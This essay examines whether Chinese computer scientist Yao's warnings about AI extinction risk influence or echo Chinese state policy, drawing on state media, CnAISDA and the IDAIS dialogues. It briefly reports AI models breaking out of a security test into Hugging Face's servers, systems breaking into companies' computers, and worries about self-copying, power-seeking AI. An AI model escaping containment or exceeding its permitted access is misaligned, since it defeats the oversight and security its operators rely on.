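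A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website was more direct. Zhong Yan's (2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") appeared on 24 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. Zhong called loss of control a real risk, but wrote that the answer was to speed up AI governance and by no means to refuse to develop and use AI. This does not strictly contradict the petition Yao signed, which would leave most AI alone. But Zhong did not mention a narrower ban, which a writer with any sympathy for one could easily have done here.

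Elsewhere in the state press, the Science and Technology Daily asked on 1 October whether AI needed to slow down, in *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026). The article contrasts the concerns of Amodei and Anthropic researchers with the view of Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called the choice between safety and speed a false one. It concludes that neglecting safety and worrying too much about it are both unwise. It quotes no Chinese scientist, although Yao had signed something stronger than Amodei's proposal almost a year earlier.

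There was also some hostility. The Taiwanese outlet Sun Media reported in *AI失控威脅人類生存 業界巨頭罕見籲減速* (2026) that Chinese official media had accused Amodei of a "Cold War strategy" to preserve an American technological monopoly. Sun Media did not name the Chinese outlet, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the accusation. But it does suggest that a Chinese official could take loss of control seriously and still refuse a slowdown designed by American companies, because it might lock in their lead.

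Scholars had more room than officials to voice concern. On 9 January, the People's Daily published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi. A month later, China Daily ran what appears to be the same interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with an editor's note about the petition to prohibit superintelligence. Zeng said it was better "to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster. The excerpts carry the newspaper's usual disclaimer.

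In October the Shanghai news site The Paper gave similar space to Nicolas Miailhe, who runs an international AI safety group. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), he argued for slowing AI without stopping it, and said China and the United States would have to agree first because neither has much reason to slow down alone. The China Youth Daily's website reprinted the interview. By signing the petition, Yao therefore went beyond anything the government had endorsed, but state media would print calls to slow down.

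The ban is the demand furthest from official policy, but officials have mostly been silent on it. On international verification, an official text is in tension with what Yao signed. Qing Yuan calls for each sovereign state to choose a model of governance that suits it, opposes imposing a single set of rules, and proposes that countries build trust through less sensitive work such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The international audits in the Beijing statement would be hard to reconcile with letting each state choose its own model.

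### Coming first is not the same as having influence

TC260 wrote about self-copying, power-seeking AI six months after Yao signed red lines against both, but the committee did not necessarily learn of the danger from him. Both texts could have drawn on a common source. Scientists outside China had been writing about such systems for years, and Zeng had raised extinction in front of a Chinese ambassador before Yao signed anything at Ditchley.

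Zhong Yan's commentary for a Party website draws the idea from OpenAI's disclosure, Elon Musk's warnings, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the Earth into paper clips, and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, given at WAIC in 2025, of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely. The commentary does not mention Yao, but he may have contributed indirectly. According to Geopolitechs, one of Hinton's main reasons for being in Shanghai that week was the IDAIS meeting that Yao's institute co-hosted.

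Events alone could also have changed officials' minds. By November 2026 AI systems had broken into real companies' computers, which gave officials good reason to worry even if they had never heard of Yao. Suppose officials were 90 per cent likely to publish something like the *Qiushi* essay by then if they had listened to him, and 80 per cent likely if they had not. Someone who started with even odds that they had listened should move only to about 53 per cent after reading the essay.

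An official text that repeated something peculiar to Yao's statements would be stronger evidence, as would a drafter's account of consulting him. The IDAIS texts contain at least two demands unusual enough for borrowing to be recognizable: a quantitative "safety case" and a third of AI research budgets for safety. Neither is in the Action Plan, the 2026 chair's statement or the *Qiushi* essay.

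## Does he speak with the state's approval, and does he criticise it?

The Chinese state approves of Yao. President Xi Jinping has praised him in a public letter, and he helps lead a network that represents China abroad with government support. There is no public sign that anyone told him what to say about AI, but in his known statements and interviews he does not criticise any particular Chinese policy, company or laboratory.

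### The letter from Xi

In 2024 Yao wrote to Xi about his twenty years at Tsinghua and his determination to contribute to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", according to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024). Xi replied on 11 June. In the full Chinese text, he thanks Yao for turning love of country into service and asks him to keep training talent, encourage work across disciplines and help China become self-reliant in science and technology. Xi does not mention AI. Yao told reporters that he was "extremely excited" and "greatly inspired" by the reply (Zhao, 2024, *President's reply seen as great honor for academic*).

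Before Xi sent his letter, Yao had signed the Ditchley and Beijing statements on existential risk, the second only three months earlier. He evidently kept Xi's goodwill after signing them. That is weak evidence that Xi agreed with them, because the letter marks an anniversary and whoever drafted it may never have thought about the statements. The letter also asks Yao to strengthen Chinese technology, which gave him a reason not to call for restraint, yet he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence 16 months later.

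Three weeks after the letter, Yao gave his starkest known warning. At the opening of WAIC in Shanghai on 4 July 2024, he said that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The quotation comes from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Yao was therefore warning of extinction in his own words 11 months before the June 2025 remark about existential risks. Premier Li Qiang also addressed the conference. Officials who disliked Yao's speech could easily have kept him off the programme the following year, but he returned to speak on a panel at the main forum.

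### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues report that a group of well-connected Chinese experts then set out to build an equivalent. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role, and several websites purported to represent a Chinese institute.

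The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) eventually joined existing institutions into a network, so the government did not have to choose one of them. Its members include Tsinghua, Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and two research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

CnAISDA does little of what the British institute does. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that it had no dedicated staff or budget and no Chinese-language website in October 2025. It mainly represents China in talks abroad. Its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

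Outsiders don't seem to know exactly how CnAISDA relates to the government. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and CnAISDA's main public voice, wrote that it had government support but did not name a department. Singer and colleagues thought the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, was a possible sponsor. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at that commission, said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI calls this the first public confirmation by an official. Government support could mean anything from permission to use China's name to approval of every speech.

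The network debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Yao's Qi Zhi Institute organised the event with Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). Xue Lan, who heads I-AIIG and advises China's cabinet, told the audience that CnAISDA would speak for China with other countries' safety institutes.

In his keynote, according to Guangming Online, Yao said that DeepSeek's low-cost models made more innovation possible but also brought risks, that safety research was flourishing in China, and that countries had to cooperate. Asked about developing countries, he proposed sending their students to places with advanced technology and urged the media to carry more voices from the Third World. A Chinese diplomat could have said all of this. Guangming also reported that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute warned of "existential risks" at the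 same event, so an editor's dislike of the term probably doesn't explain its absence from the account of Yao's speech.

The document that CnAISDA handed out went further than the keynote. It called for early warning thresholds for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and for the means to stop dangerous models from spreading. The Chinese version uses *shengcunxing fengxian*, the same term for existential risk as the Ditchley statement. CnAISDA is not a ministry, so this is not an official position, but a body with state support was using the vocabulary of Yao's joint statements 21 months before the *Qiushi* essay on human survival.

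### Officials and foreigners around the dialogues

The Chinese side of IDAIS overlaps heavily with CnAISDA. Elmgren and colleagues name seven people as CnAISDA's leading figures. The lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* show that five of them signed the Shanghai statement of July 2025: Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Xu Wei of Yao's own institute, and Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT is one of the two ministry research bodies in the network, and another member of its staff, Hu Naying, also signed. People in such posts would be unlikely to sign a text that they expected their superiors to resent.

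After the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers did not name the officials, and hosts are usually polite to eminent visitors. A press report reposted by Today in the Markets described the officials' presence as a signal of "tacit official endorsement". That reads too much into it, because British government officials were among the 24 people who signed the same statement, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, and their signatures did not make the red lines British policy.

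At the Shanghai meeting, Yao gained access to someone more powerful, Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Chen received him along with Geoffrey Hinton and two American technology executives, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. TMTPost's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Raises Alarm on AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* dates Chen's meeting with Hinton and other guests to the morning of 24 July, while the dialogue was still going on. Chen spoke of combining development with safety. The official summary does not show whether anyone raised loss of control, though it was Hinton's main public topic that week.

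However, the dialogues have a foreign organiser, the Safe AI Forum, which describes itself as an American non-profit in *Our mission*. It began as a project of the research group FAR.AI and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). It takes no money from AI companies. The Packard Foundation, also American, gave $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, according to its page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Only two of the five meetings took place in China, both with Chinese co-hosts.

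The participants also write the statements themselves. In London they drafted the text together over three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS. No Chinese official could dictate it, because Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell could refuse to sign. But the Chinese signatories could refuse too, so a sentence that would have got them into trouble at home was unlikely to survive the drafting. The organisers also know their Chinese partners well. Six weeks before London, Safe AI Forum staff visited I-AIIG and met experts from CnAISDA and CAICT, according to I-AIIG (2026).

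### What Yao has left alone

Yao is not known to have criticised Chinese AI companies for failing to keep a safety pledge, or to have objected to Chinese military AI or any government policy. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, and two other Chinese companies later joined the pledge. By October 2025 none of the three had kept it, according to Elmgren and colleagues, who add that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines alongside Yao, and its chief scientist, a Tsinghua professor, had signed the Venice statement.

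Yao came closest to criticising the state on open-weight models, many of whose leading developers are Chinese. When Fu Ying launched CnAISDA, she defended these models against Bengio, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find even if it also makes misuse easier. Fourteen months later Yao signed the London text, which called for removing high-risk biological knowledge from the models' training data. In practice, this would heavily affect Chinese companies. But it was a joint text, and when Yao himself spoke about DeepSeek in Paris, he balanced the risks with praise.

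This silence is weak evidence of whether Yao speaks for the state. A spokesman would have no reason to criticise his own side, but a scientist might also stay silent to avoid embarrassing officials he hoped to persuade, or to keep within the limits of public debate. Yao may also agree with the policies, think military matters lie outside his field, or make his complaints in private. Open criticism of a named Chinese policy would be far more informative, because only an independent speaker would be likely to offer it.

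### How far other Chinese scholars go

Zeng Yi's warnings have gone at least as far as Yao's and have appeared more often in the state press. Besides his interviews in the People's Daily and China Daily, he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026 that the risk of AI replacing humans and driving them extinct had always existed. Guancha put the remark in its headline.

Zeng also said there that nobody will ever build an AI that is mathematically safe. He had given his reasons on 30 April at a Capitol Hill event hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders, citing the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Their theorems show that no single method can settle every question about every program, but they do not rule out proving that a particular system has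 a particular property. The Beijing statement, which Zeng and Yao both signed, accepts mathematical proofs as evidence of safety. Zeng's pessimism about proof fits poorly with that statement, so it looks like his own view.

Xue Lan spoke at the same event. When Sanders asked him what China was doing about the risks, he described a system in which officials and companies work together and the state avoids heavy punishment unless the public is in clear danger. He conceded that it "still has weaknesses and problems here and there". This mild concession is closer to criticism of Chinese policy than anything known from Yao. I-AIIG, the institute that Xue heads, left it out of its account of the event, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), though the headline mentions existential risks.

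Others reject that vocabulary. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) argues that talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley and presents American companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. The essay first appeared in China Daily, and Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua republished it; the Inquirer column on the same theme appears to be another reprint. Dong treats China's preferred phrase, "global public good", as a strategic narrative too, and considers a single global framework neither achievable nor necessary. But Yao, Fu and many Western scientists had signed a statement in Venice with "global public good" in its title, so the phrase is less distinctively Chinese than Dong suggests.

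Shing-Tung Yau, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, said "I'm not at all worried that AI will replace us" during a debate about AI and the future of mathematical discovery. He may have meant only that mathematicians will keep their jobs. Even so, the state news agency Xinhua put the remark in the headline of a short video item on 27 November (*Shing-Tung Yau*, 2026), 11 days after *Qiushi* had printed a warning about human survival.

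Some of this variety predates IDAIS. Zhang Bo, a senior AI scientist at Tsinghua, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI, signed the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He later said the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*.

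Chinese scholars can evidently disagree in public about how dangerous AI is, whether to slow it down and who benefits from calling its risks "existential", so Yao did not have to be especially brave to say that AI threatens humanity. He also did not have to say it to please anyone, since Dong and Yau could publish quite different views. None of these scholars attacks a ministry, a law or a Chinese company by name. Some may have tried, but outsiders would not know about an article that a censor stopped.

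### Persuader, permitted critic or diplomatic asset?

Three explanations could fit this evidence, and more than one may be true. Singer and colleagues favour the first, that Yao is persuading the state. They call him, Fu and Xue "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their standing and contacts to get an idea adopted. If they are right, Yao would raise dangers before officials do, seek out officials in person, and see policy move in his direction. He did warn about existential risk early, and he has met a Politburo member.

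Policy has also moved somewhat. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments much like those made in Seoul. The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, and its official summary included calls for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

But the expert who briefed the Politburo at that session was Zheng Nanning, a former university president, not Yao. Xi did speak about loss of control in July 2026, but he may have meant something broader. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* points to an essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal, which suggests a concern with preserving human judgement and power. Singer and colleagues themselves think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. They argue that the scientists could make use of this ambition, since officials got their part in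 the discussions while the scientists got a platform that might later acquire powers at home. The platform had not done so by October 2025.

On the second account, Yao says what he believes within limits he understands. Logogram argues that prudent Chinese experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines but have considerable leeway on questions the leadership has not decided. If so, scholars should disagree on open questions and go quiet on settled ones, which is roughly what they do. One objection is that this account explains too much, since anything published must have been permissible. A defender can reply that it would be proved wrong if the leadership took a firm line on superintelligence and Yao kept contradicting it without consequences. Officials have not yet taken such a line, so the account has not been tested in this way.

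If Yao is mainly useful to Chinese diplomacy, he should warn more loudly abroad than at home and sound most official when he represents China. The Paris keynote and CnAISDA's English-only website both fit this well. Americans who want restraint also cite him. Sanders asked his panel whether Yao was exaggerating when he spoke of existential risks, and MIRI counts him among its promising signals from China.

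Yao's opening speech at WAIC fits poorly with the view that his warnings are a show for foreigners, because he gave his most alarming one in Shanghai. Logogram also doubts this view, since most of the warnings it examined were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences. But those warnings came from Huang, Zhang and a third scientist, Zhou Bowen, so the evidence may apply less to Yao, who has a much larger foreign audience. The superintelligence petition is stronger evidence against the view, because a diplomat gains little from a demand that his own government has not accepted.

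People who hold the diplomatic view can answer that it doesn't require Yao to be insincere or under orders. Officials could give a sincere man a platform because his sincerity helps them. That would explain their support for him whatever his motives, and it would be compatible with both of the other accounts. The benefit to Beijing is uncertain, however. After the Sanders event, Fox News reported that the senator was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials", and the Washington Post called his hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy.
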